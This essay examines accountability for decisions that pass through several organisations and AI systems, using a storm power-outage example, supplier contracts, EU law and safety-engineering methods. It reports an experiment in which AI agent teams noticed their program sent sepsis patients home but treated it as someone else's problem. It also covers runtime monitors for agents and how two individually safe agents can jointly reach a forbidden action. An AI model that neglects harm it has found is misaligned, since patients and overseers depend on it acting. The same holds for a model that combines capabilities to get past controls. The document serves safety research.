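| Power company | A final decision on where crews go | Nothing further, since the decision is its own |

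A 99.9% uptime guarantee allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. All 43 could fall on the evening of the storm without breaching the guarantee. If the interruption lasts longer, the usual remedy is a credit on the next bill. The computers also count as working when they return a wrong ranking, such as one with an empty house at the top.

### What suppliers publish

Real terms divide decisions in much the same way. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells data about businesses, does not warrant the "accuracy, completeness or timeliness" of the services on its website, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The lack of a timeliness warranty matters most for stale data. These are website terms, so a large customer may have negotiated better ones.

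In the May 2025 edition of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI promised that its services would work broadly as its documentation described, but did not promise accurate content. Customers were responsible for their input and "solely responsible" for judging whether the output was accurate and suitable for their purpose. The newer January 2026 edition still excludes indirect damages and limits what a customer can recover to the fees of the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*.

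OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, warn users of its financial products that data and output may be "inaccurate, delayed, or outdated", and leave them responsible for their decisions. People who use its agents must provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic's *K12 terms* for schools similarly make the customer decide whether an output is appropriate and whether a person should review it.

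Neither the data supplier nor the AI supplier accepts the duty to confirm that a fact is still true when somebody relies on it. Dun & Bradstreet does not guarantee that its data is current, and OpenAI treats the input as the customer's responsibility. A company that buys from both has the duty by default, even if it has no way to carry it out. In the storm case, the power company can ring households, but only the health authority knows when a clinic last confirmed each address, and the contract does not require the authority to share that date.

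The same gap applies to updates. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers of an update only if it "materially reduces" what the services can do. If the firm had made the same promise to the power company, it might not have had to give notice of version 5 of the ranking model, because only the scores changed and not the order of the homes. OpenAI could also suspend a customer without warning in some circumstances, such as a security emergency, so customers still needed a fallback.

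The cap on liability makes it hard to recover the cost of a mistake from a supplier. Suppose the firm pays an AI supplier £20,000 a year to read clinic notes, and a misread note contributes to an injury that costs the firm £1 million. Under a cap like OpenAI's, the firm could recover at most £20,000 unless an exception such as gross negligence applied. The 2025 agreement also required customers to cover OpenAI's costs if third parties brought claims over the customers' applications.

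Such terms have a reasonable defence. A company that sells the same model for writing advertisements and for reading clinic notes can't price the risk of each use, and if it had to insure them all, it would probably charge everyone more or turn risky customers away. But the complaint about these terms dates back to at least 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. One was that software companies claimed ownership without accepting liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Nissenbaum, returns to the four barriers and finds that machine learning adds new difficulties.

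### Many suppliers and one operator

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that outcomes often come from several organisations working together through flows of data, with no single organisation controlling the whole. Each can see the organisations it deals with directly but little beyond them, a limit Cobbe and her colleagues call the accountability horizon. The power company knows the firm but may not know that the firm sends clinic notes to a language model, and the model's supplier has probably never heard of the power company.

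If this is right, asking each organisation to account for its own part will miss harm that arises between the parts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not learn about a risk from the supplier: the supplier keeps the risk confidential, the supplier does not know it has created the risk, or the risk arises only when the supplier's technology is combined with somebody else's. More disclosure would help with the first but not much with the others. Outsiders can't easily trace the supply chains either, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document who supplies whom.

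The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, and the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Her main cases are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, neither of which involved a learned model. At Three Mile Island, a light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

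A few selected accidents can't show how often this happens, but experiments give the idea some support. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which people judged a harmful mistake where responsibility was shared and unclear. They held a human more responsible when the human's partner was an AI than when it was another person. In other research, people blamed the human more for an AI's mistake merely because the system had a manual mode.

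This is worrying for M. Shah, whose name is on the log and who could, in theory, have overridden any of the 400 placements. Amazon's explanation of "user error" and the NHS's explanation of "human error" for the false diabetes diagnosis also fit Elish's pattern. Both may be accurate, but they make it easy to stop before asking why one engineer could delete a live system, or why the software let a distracted member of staff save the wrong version.

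Cobbe, Veale and Singh explain why it is hard to tell who is responsible, while Elish explains why people may quickly assign responsibility anyway. The two accounts are compatible because the visible operator stands out more when an investigator can see fewer of the organisations involved.

### The case for the deployer

The obvious alternative is to hold the deployer responsible, meaning the organisation that uses the system. The deployer chooses the system, decides what it may do, knows the setting, and can usually switch it off. Unlike the cloud provider, the power company knows that a ranking will send crews into a flooded district at night. An injured person also benefits from being able to hold one organisation to account instead of facing four that blame one another.

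Several software executives make this case in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*. Jerry Caviston of Archive360 accepts that a supplier may share responsibility for a defect, but says a company cannot give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. Donna Wilczek of Basware says that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On that view, the executive who approved the workflow answers for its design, and a reviewer answers only for what they could actually decide. Software executives stand to benefit from Caviston's claim, but Wilczek's distinction would protect Shah as well as the vendor.

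A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) reports that the airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate entity, and that the tribunal held the airline responsible. The airline could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with its own policy. The power company has no such document to compare with the health authority's list, so the case is weaker support for holding the deployer solely responsible when another organisation holds the facts.

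*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems fairer, and it would give suppliers more reason to look for risks. But dividing responsibility after the harm leaves nobody assigned beforehand to check the whole decision. Deployers are best placed to organise that check, provided that suppliers have to give them the information they need for it. Without that information, whoever makes the final decision may be unable to check it properly. Palantir left the quality of the data at Minab to the government, and Homeland Security left decisions about voters to the states, but the states could not search the federal records that would have settled many cases.

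### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act divides duties between suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the relevant articles. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stand-alone group includes AI used in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, so it might include a European version of the storm ranking if the model counts as a safety component of the electricity supply.

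Article 14 will require the provider, usually the maker, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 will require the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in use. A dispatcher with 400 homes and 50 seconds arguably lacks that support.

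Article 26 also requires the deployer to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only as far as it controls the data, and the power company does not control the medical list. Article 25 requires the provider to have a written agreement with suppliers of the tools, services and components in its system, giving it the information and technical access it needs to comply. This would probably cover the language model that reads clinic notes. It is much less clear that a health authority's monthly list counts as a component or a service.

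The provider therefore has to check its system, and the deployer has to monitor it in use. Neither article requires anyone to follow a decision from the clinic's first record to the crew's arrival. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, takes over the provider's duties. This concentrates responsibility, but only for the AI system.

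The new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defects even if they were not negligent. Contracts cannot take away the injured person's right to compensation, so a patient could claim against the firm whatever it had agreed with the power company. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them.

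Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, which comes close to covering the combined decision. A patient's lawyer could argue that ranking software should reject addresses nobody has confirmed for a year. But the directive does not treat information as a product, so the health authority's list would probably fall outside it. It also covers mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a European voter who lost a registration, or a job seeker who lost a payment, could not use it for that loss alone. Because the directive sets out who pays after harm, it gives companies a motive to check the whole decision but does not assign anyone to do it.

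England's health service comes closest to assigning the check. It has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. The 2018 editions of both require a clinical safety officer who is a qualified clinician, a hazard log, and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The deployer has to assess the software in its own setting rather than rely only on the maker's assessment.

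The maker of Annie, the tool that probably added the false diabetes diagnosis, could list an invented diagnosis as a hazard and staff review as the safeguard. The surgery would then have to ask whether its staff have time for that review and whether the software makes it easy to save the wrong draft. If the surgery only copies the safeguard into its own log, both documents look complete although nobody has tested whether the review works. Even a careful surgery would assess only its own use of Annie. Neither standard clearly puts one person in charge of the path from the summary, through the patient's record, to another service's invitation for an eye test.

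### Asking managers who answers for a mistake

Where the law does not name a responsible person, organisations can name one themselves, but many apparently have not. The Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). They disagreed about who should answer for an AI agent's serious mistake, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*. About a quarter chose the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

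Only a quarter chose the nearest operator, which is some evidence against a general rule that the operator gets the blame. But managers may respond differently after an accident than they do in a survey. Jeremy Korst, who worked on the study, said senior leaders most often replied that they had never thought about who was accountable, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, which cites Bloomberg. In the same survey, 48% of managers said they let AI do a task only after a person approves it. Many companies therefore seem to require a person's approval without having agreed what that person is accountable for.

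Two other surveys also suggest that responsibility is often unclear. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34% of top executives surveyed by the consultancy Pearl Meyer said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members. The problem seems worse between companies. HFS Research, an analyst firm, found that 80% of its respondents thought accountability was unclear when a partner makes the wrong decision. All three surveys measure opinions, and none shows that unclear ownership led to more mistakes.

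### A safety lead for a team of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether ownership changes the result. They asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient.

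No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even a program that treated no one unnecessarily would cost about $1,445 per patient, which was above the cost goal. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared the choice of a single agent with that of a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

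With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Transcripts suggest this was because agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and so were less likely to discover that it was sending sick patients home. When they did discover it, they were more likely to treat it as somebody else's problem.

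The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points and averaged over the models. The last column gives the gain that remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
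| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the finished program and authorised to change any file. Most of the benefit of having a safety lead disappears after adjusting for testing and repairs, which suggests that the role worked by getting somebody to test the whole program and act on the result. The document seems to have worked instead by making each programmer more cautious. The researchers did not control which runs included testing or repairs, so the adjustment is suggestive but doesn't prove the mechanism.

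Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably close the gap. Neither did making them report concerns to the manager or having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A contract clause that makes all parties jointly responsible for safety may have the same weakness.

The safety lead alone worked unevenly on two of the five models, and combining it with the document was the most reliable approach. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest, and the combination brought all but one model close to the single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They also used the single agent's choice as the standard, so part of what they call a safety gain is a decision to spend more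 on treatment, which a hospital with a fixed budget might dispute.

The result doesn't apply directly to organisations, because these agents shared one set of files and the lead could rewrite any of them. Nobody in the storm case has that power. The power company could name a manager to check the whole decision, but that manager can't edit the health authority's list or the firm's model. Contracts would have to make up for some of this by giving the manager the date each address was last confirmed, notice of any change in how the model scores homes, and the right to set the ranking aside without a penalty. If the health authority refused to give the dates or didn't have them, the manager would at least know before the storm that nobody had agreed to check the addresses, and could start ringing patients.

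## Why can parts that each meet their rules produce an unsafe decision?

A manager checking the whole storm decision needs a way to find what nobody has agreed to do. Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning for this. For each part of a system, they write down an assumption, which is what must be true of the part's inputs, and a guarantee, which is what its output must then satisfy. *Pacti* (2023) calls this pair a contract, and a part meets it by delivering the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. If the assumption is false, any output meets the contract.

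Suppose a decision has n parts with assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and guarantees G₁ to Gₙ. The decision is safe if three statements are true:

1. Every part meets its contract: if Aᵢ holds, so does Gᵢ.
2. Every Aᵢ does hold, because another part guarantees it or somebody checks it.
3. G₁ to Gₙ together imply that the decision is safe.

A decision can be unsafe even when every part meets its own contract, because the contracts may rest on false assumptions or their combined guarantees may not be enough to ensure safety.

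Two parts can also make promises that depend on each other. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes the usual pattern, in which one part guarantees p if it gets q, another guarantees q if it gets p, and together they deliver both. Suppose the firm promises to flag doubtful homes as long as dispatchers report mistakes, and the dispatchers promise to report mistakes as long as the firm flags doubtful homes. If the firm flags nothing and the dispatchers report nothing, both have kept their promises. The pattern works only if one of them has to start regardless of what the other does.

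### The storm decision as a table

The storm decision counts as safe if a crew restores power before dark to every patient who uses a breathing machine. Suppose the firm has gone back to version 4 of its model, which scores every listed home with a breathing machine above 80.

| Party | Assumes | Guarantees | Who covers the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health authority | Clinics pass on their records | Every 30 days, a list that matches those records | The clinics |
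| Cloud provider | The firm has installed its program | Working computers for 99.9% of each month | The firm |
| Firm | The computers are working | A ranking within ten minutes | The cloud provider, and the duty manager checks |
| Firm | The list gives every patient's present address | Every patient's home scores above 80 | Nobody |
| Power company | Every patient's home scores above 80 | Crews get every address that scores above 80 | The firm |
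| Crews | They get the addresses in time | Power at each of those addresses before dark | The power company |

Suppose a patient moves in the spring, the storm comes in the autumn, and an auditor then visits each of the five parties. All five pass, even though the patient has no power. The health authority's list matches the clinic's record, which still has the old address. The cloud provider's computers ran all month. The firm's model scored the old address above 80, which was correct given that list. The power company gave the crews every address above 80, and the crews restored power to all of them before dark.

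The firm has not broken its contract, because its assumption was false. The computer at the English chemical reactor also did what its specification required.

Rewording a contract can hide the gap. If the firm promises only to rank whatever list it receives, it no longer assumes anything about the addresses, and every assumption in the table is covered. But the guarantees no longer imply that a crew will reach the patient. A reviewer who looks only for uncovered assumptions would miss this, so somebody also has to check whether the guarantees imply the intended outcome.

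### Adding the missing guarantee

The new guarantee has to be as strong as the assumption it covers. Suppose the health authority promises that somebody has confirmed every address within the past 94 days, which limits the chance that an entry is outdated to 5%. If the storm cuts off 40 patients whose entries are all at that limit, the chance that all 40 addresses are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The health authority would have kept its promise, but the firm's assumption would probably still be false.

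The health authority could make a stronger promise, to contact the patients when forecasters warn of a storm. It texts each one, rings those who don't reply, and gives the firm a corrected list with every address marked as confirmed or unconfirmed. It has to do this before the storm arrives, because the storm may cut the telephones too. In the same example, the assumption that failed is now true. The patient replies with the new address, the model scores it above 80, and a crew restores the power.

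This guarantee itself assumes that patients can be reached. Nobody can promise that, but the health authority knows who replied, so it can check. The power company then needs a rule for unconfirmed homes, such as sending someone to knock on the door. A patient whose machine came from a private supplier may still be missing from the list, so the table needs another row for whether the list is complete.

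Software can check some assumptions at a handoff. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which turns contracts for AI agents into small checking programs. These monitor the calls between an agent and its tools, and can block an action or examine a log afterwards. Because they check assumptions and guarantees separately, an investigator can tell whether the agent failed to meet its guarantees or received an input it wasn't meant to handle. In the storm case, such a program could reject an address that had no recent confirmation date. It couldn't detect that the patient had moved after the address was last confirmed, because the list wouldn't show the move.

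### Two safe agents and one forbidden result

In the storm table, an assumption was false, but danger can also arise when every statement about the individual parts is true. Spera (2026) proves this for AI agents in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, using a model in which each agent has a set of capabilities and rules determine which new capabilities follow from those already present.

The smallest case needs two agents and three capabilities. Suppose one agent at the power company can change addresses on the list (u₁) and another can approve a ranking (u₂). The company forbids agents from sending a crew to a house of their choice without a person's agreement (f). Agents can do f only by combining u₁ and u₂.

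The test for a set of capabilities is to apply the rules until nothing new appears. Neither agent can reach f alone, because the first has only u₁, the second has only u₂, and no rule applies to either capability by itself. When the two capabilities are combined, the rule applies and gives f. Spera's theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is unsafe.

The danger requires at least three capabilities, because the forbidden one must differ from the two that the agents start with. It also requires a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, one of the agents could reach alone anything they could reach together. Giving each agent its own account with few permissions is still worthwhile, but it doesn't determine what two agents can do together.

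A computer that has all the capabilities and rules can quickly check whether the combination is safe. Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether a dangerous set is minimal, meaning that removing any single capability would make it safe. This seems to be a mistake, since one can remove each capability in turn and repeat the quick check, but it doesn't affect the theorem. The greater difficulty in practice is that the agents may belong to different organisations, none of which has the full list of capabilities.

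Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools and found that 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) contained joint dependencies, where a step needs two or more earlier results together. This does not show that the results were dangerous. An automatic rule identified many of the dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it may have counted too many or too few.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no list of approved agents can identify exactly which pairs are safe. For example, sender 1 might send the number 1 and sender 2 the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program only if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 only if it gets a 2. Each of the four agents is harmless alone. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows both pairs must include all four agents. That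 list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

A list can still prevent every dangerous pair if it is stricter than necessary, for example by approving no receivers at all. The proof therefore does not rule out cautious certification, but such certification would reject some combinations that would have been safe.

Franco and Gershenson also show that a computer can in principle check a whole system if its memory, inputs and running time are limited. But each added part multiplies the number of states to check. Five parts with 1,000 possible states each have a million billion combinations, so an exhaustive check is rarely practical.

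### Fair advertisers and an unfair result

Computer scientists had found a similar problem with fairness several years earlier. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a definition called individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for a given task to have similar chances of each outcome. Who counts as similar depends on the task. For example, two people may be equally qualified for a job but differ in how likely they are to buy household goods.

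Suppose an employer and a shop compete for one advertising space on a web page, and the shop wins whenever both bid. If p is the chance that the shop bids for a person and p′ is the chance that the employer does, the person sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − p)p′. The numbers below are invented.

| | New parent | Equally qualified person without children |
|---|---|---|
| Employer bids (p′) | 80% | 80% |
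| Shop bids (p) | 50% | 10% |
| Person sees the job advertisement | 40% | 72% |

The employer treats both people identically, and the shop treats them differently for a reason relevant to its task. An audit of either advertiser alone would find nothing unfair, yet the new parent is much less likely to learn of the job. Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair classifiers with this problem exist for any two tasks in which people differ, whatever rule decides between competing bids. They also cite a field study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because of competing demand for their attention.

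Fairness can also fail when several organisations perform the same task. Suppose two students differ slightly in ability, and a college is fair if their chances of admission differ by at most 10 percentage points. Three colleges each give one student a 20% chance and the other a 30% chance, so each college meets the rule. If the colleges decide independently, the students' chances of getting into at least one are 48.8% and 65.7%, a gap of almost 17 points. With 20 colleges the gap would be only about one point, because both students would almost certainly get in somewhere.

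Dwork and Ilvento offer a fix for the advertising case that doesn't change either advertiser's method. The web page picks one advertiser at random, and only that one decides whether to bid. If the page picks each advertiser half the time, both people see the job advertisement with a probability of 40%. This is fair under their definition, but it lowers the second person's probability from 72% without helping the new parent, and it leaves the space empty more often.

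They also show that components that look unfair on their own can sometimes form a fair system. An auditor who tests only the components may therefore reject a fair system as well as approve an unfair one.

### The counterexamples are small

Spera argues, correctly, that the small example of two agents that are dangerous together isolates the cause of the danger, and that better design of the separate components can't remove that cause. A reader could still object that anyone can invent such a pair, and the example doesn't show how often safe parts fail to make a safe whole.

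Some evidence comes from larger systems. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports failures across several families and sizes of language model. Changing the order in which models spoke could change the result dramatically, and early judgments spread whether or not they were correct. Some systems met a fairness measure only by giving up on the task. The paper concludes that the pattern of connections is the main determinant of safety, a stronger claim than that the pattern matters. In the sepsis experiment, too, teams of agents often caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. But neither result measures how often separately certified systems fail in ordinary use.

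Engineers also routinely combine parts into safe systems. Rushby agrees that predicting a system from its components works pretty well "most of the time", but safety-critical systems need more than that. At the time of his 2011 talk, the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only complete aeroplanes and engines, because it wanted to consider how parts would interact in a particular aircraft, including when one failed.

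Aircraft designers also limit how parts can affect one another. Older aircraft had a separate computer for each function, such as the brakes or the autopilot. In newer aircraft, functions share computers, but partitioning prevents a fault in one program from affecting the others except through the connections in the design. Partitioning wouldn't have helped in the storm case, because the old address arrived through one of those connections in the expected format.

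Rushby uses a self-checking pair as an example to show how to look for missing assumptions. Two identical controllers receive the same data, and a checker compares their outputs and signals a fault if they disagree. Rushby used a computer to search a description of this design for any case in which the output was wrong but the checker gave no signal. Each case revealed a missing assumption, which he added before searching again.

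The search produced four assumptions. Two fail only if two parts fail at once and their outputs happen to agree, which is unlikely. A third fails if the controllers receive different data but give the same output, and the designer can remove this assumption by having the checker compare the inputs as well. The fourth is that when both controllers receive the same data, the data is correct. Rushby considers this the one to worry about. Asking a dispatcher to check the ranking against the list that produced it has the same weakness, because the check assumes the list is correct.

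So the objection is sound for systems whose designers have found the assumptions and controlled the connections. Rushby's method depends on a description of the whole design, and he notes that true components are designed without knowledge of each other. Their assumptions and guarantees would match only by luck. In the storm case, nobody designed the whole system, so there is less reason to expect a match.

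### Carrying evidence through a pipeline

A possible remedy is to attach each part's safety evidence to its output. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a standard record, called a formal safety assertion, for every dataset, model and tool. Each record names and describes a property, and gives the measure, the result, the test conditions and a link to the evidence. It also includes a digital fingerprint of the tested file, so evidence about version 4 of a model can't be mistaken for evidence about version 5.

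Rules then calculate the evidence for what developers build from these parts. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. Its developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The software takes the weighted average, (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000)/10,000, and records 0.92 for the combined collection. Other rules make one claim depend on another, so that a good test score doesn't count if the model's training failed. If the evidence doesn't meet a set policy, the software blocks the release.

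This would help with several failures in the storm case. The date when someone last confirmed an address could stay attached to it until it reached the dispatcher, and a threshold approved for one model couldn't carry over to another without anyone noticing. But the combined numbers need careful interpretation, because the 0.92 accuracy is right for a document chosen at random, and users will experience accuracy closer to 0.80 if most of them ask about the new topics.

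Zhao also suggests a cautious rule for two models that vote together: the pair gets the lower of their two scores, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 get 0.6. But if the models never fail on the same input, they are both right only 40% of the time, and a system that treats disagreement as a failure would score 0.4. Whether the lower score is cautious enough depends on how the system combines the votes and how the errors overlap, which can't be determined from either model's record alone.

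The larger limit is that the software can combine only claims somebody thought to make. If no record mentions whether the addresses are current, the policy check can still pass. Zhao's system also monitors the finished product, and in the example it restores the previous version when the factual error rate among sampled answers rises to 5%. This monitoring could reveal an assumption nobody wrote down. However, the chatbot is an illustration, and Zhao doesn't measure whether the method prevents harm.

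### A proof covers a model of the world

Proving mathematically that each step meets its rules would not remove the problem either. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, but its radar had picked up the rising moon. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

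In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) uses this case to ask what it would have meant to prove the system correct. Such a proof shows that a program fits a model of the world, and any model has to leave things out. The station's designers had not expected radar reflections from the moon, so a program could have matched their model and still raised the alarm. Smith concludes that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its designers intended.

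*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must prove that an action keeps within an agreed contract before taking it. A separate program blocks the action if the proof is wrong. This ensures a safe outcome only if two further conditions hold. Fidelity means that the system's records continue to match the world. Adequacy means that the outcome is safe whenever the records are true and satisfy the contract.

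The storm case shows how hard it is for a record to have both fidelity and adequacy. The record "the clinic confirmed this address on 20 October" has fidelity because it stays true. But it isn't adequate, because it doesn't ensure that a crew will find the patient there a year later. The record "the patient lives at this address" would be adequate, but it stops being true when the patient moves. Only new information from outside the system, such as from a call to the patient, can show whether the address is still current.

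*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) makes a similar point about proofs of AI safety. For a proof to show that a system in use is safe, among other conditions, the program that checks the proof must be reliable, the mathematical definition of safety must capture what people mean by safety, and the system must match the one in the proof.

Proofs are still useful because they can rule out whole classes of error inside the model, and AI is making them much easier to write. Ciliberto and colleagues want each remaining assumption to have a named party responsible for it, which the storm table lacked. As proofs become easier to write, checking those assumptions against the world will probably make up a larger share of the work.

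### When to certify parts and when to test the whole

Certifying the parts is enough when their assumptions are all stated and met, they affect one another only through known connections, and their guarantees together imply the property that matters. For example, if each party keeps its promise about delays, adding up the promised intervals shows that the list on the dispatchers' screens is at most 31.25 days behind the health authority's records, and nobody has to test the whole chain. Rushby gives a security example, in which secret data can reach a public network only through a program that removes the secrets. If partitioning blocks every other route and that program works, no secrets reach the public network.

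An end-to-end test is necessary when safety depends on a fact that no part observes, on people working under pressure, or on combinations that nobody has analysed. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that software engineers have long studied faults that appear only with particular combinations of settings. Engineers don't have to test every combination. If each of the eight things that govern the storm decision has an old and a new version, there are 256 combinations, but six well-chosen ones include every pair of versions. Those six would have tested version 5 of the model with the old threshold of 80. They could still miss a fault that needs three particular versions at once.

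The test has to measure the outcome as well as whether the software runs. For the storm decision, someone could pick a few patients at random, ask where they live now, and check whether the ranking would send a crew to that address. If 390 of 2,000 addresses are out of date, asking 14 patients gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong address. The phone calls take about an hour and can find a fault that five audits missed. The sample can't come only from the health authority's list, because that would exclude patients missing from the list.

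Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, the power company would have to ask roughly 3,000 patients to have the same 95% chance of finding it, which is more patients than the list contains. For such faults, it has to rely mainly on reviewing the assumptions in advance.

An end-to-end test also needs permission from everyone involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems of AI agents that one organisation governs from those that several organisations share under agreed rules. An organisation can act on the whole of a system it governs alone, but not on the whole of a shared one. The storm decision is also shared, so it may not be tested in full until a storm hits unless the contracts give the power company the right to test all of it.

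## How do you map the handoffs and the versions in force, and does the map find failures?

The power company can map the storm decision even if it can't yet test all of it. The map starts from the harm, a breathing machine that stops, and works back to the first recorded fact. This keeps the map small, because only a few of a health authority's many files affect where a crew goes. The patient needed a crew at the door, the crew needed an address from a dispatcher, the dispatcher needed it from the ranking, and so on back to the clinic where the patient once gave that address.

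The path branches because whether a home gets a crew depends on its score and the threshold as well as its address, and the threshold traces back to a test in March. A branch is complete when it reaches someone who saw or heard the fact, such as the receptionist who asked for the address or the engineer who ran the test. If it ends at a file, the person drawing the map still has to find out who wrote the entry and when.

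It helps to follow one real record, such as Thomas Reed's, and to ask the sender and the receiver about it separately. Differences between their answers may show how the handoff actually works, whereas a manual describes how it should work. In the Fargo case, asking the other police force one question would probably have revealed that nobody had searched for the face of the woman at the bank.

### The storm decision, one handoff at a time

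This map shows the decision on 14 November, when version 5 of the model was running with the old threshold. The column headings give the sender and receiver, starting with the handoff closest to the harm.

| | Dispatcher to crew | Firm to dispatcher | Health authority to firm | Clinic to health authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Addresses to reconnect before dark | Homes in order, with scores | Homes with breathing machines | Patient's address and equipment |
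| Identifier | Street address | Customer account | Patient number, name and address | Patient number |
| Age limit | Same day | 30 minutes for the outage map, none for addresses | 30 days since the last list | None |
| Versions in force | Storm procedure 6, dispatch software 7.3 | Model 5, threshold 80 (approved with model 4) | Data contract, June amendment | Unknown |
| Assumption passed on | The patient is at this address | Every patient's home scores above 80 | Every address is current | Patients report when they move |
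| Who may stop it | Duty manager | Duty dispatcher | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fallback | Radio | Telephone line | Last month's list | None |
| How corrections travel back | Crew radios the dispatcher | No route agreed | No route agreed | No route agreed |

The earlier table of assumptions and guarantees covered what each party promised, and this map adds what happens to a record as it moves. The identifier changes from a patient number to a customer account, so a program has to match the two and could assign the machine to the wrong Thomas Reed. If the monthly list fails to arrive, the fallback is an older list with the same outdated addresses.

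The bottom row is probably the most worrying. A crew that finds an empty house can tell the dispatcher, but nobody has agreed to pass that information on from there.

### From the map to unsafe actions

The map shows where information goes, but not which actions could hurt someone. Analysts can look for those actions using Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the method into four stages: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, list the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them.

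A loss is an outcome that the people affected will not accept. In the storm case, the main loss is that a patient dies or is injured because a breathing machine has no power. Losses don't have to be physical. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) includes loss of fairness in its account of the method, which it applies to an AI system that shortlists job applicants.

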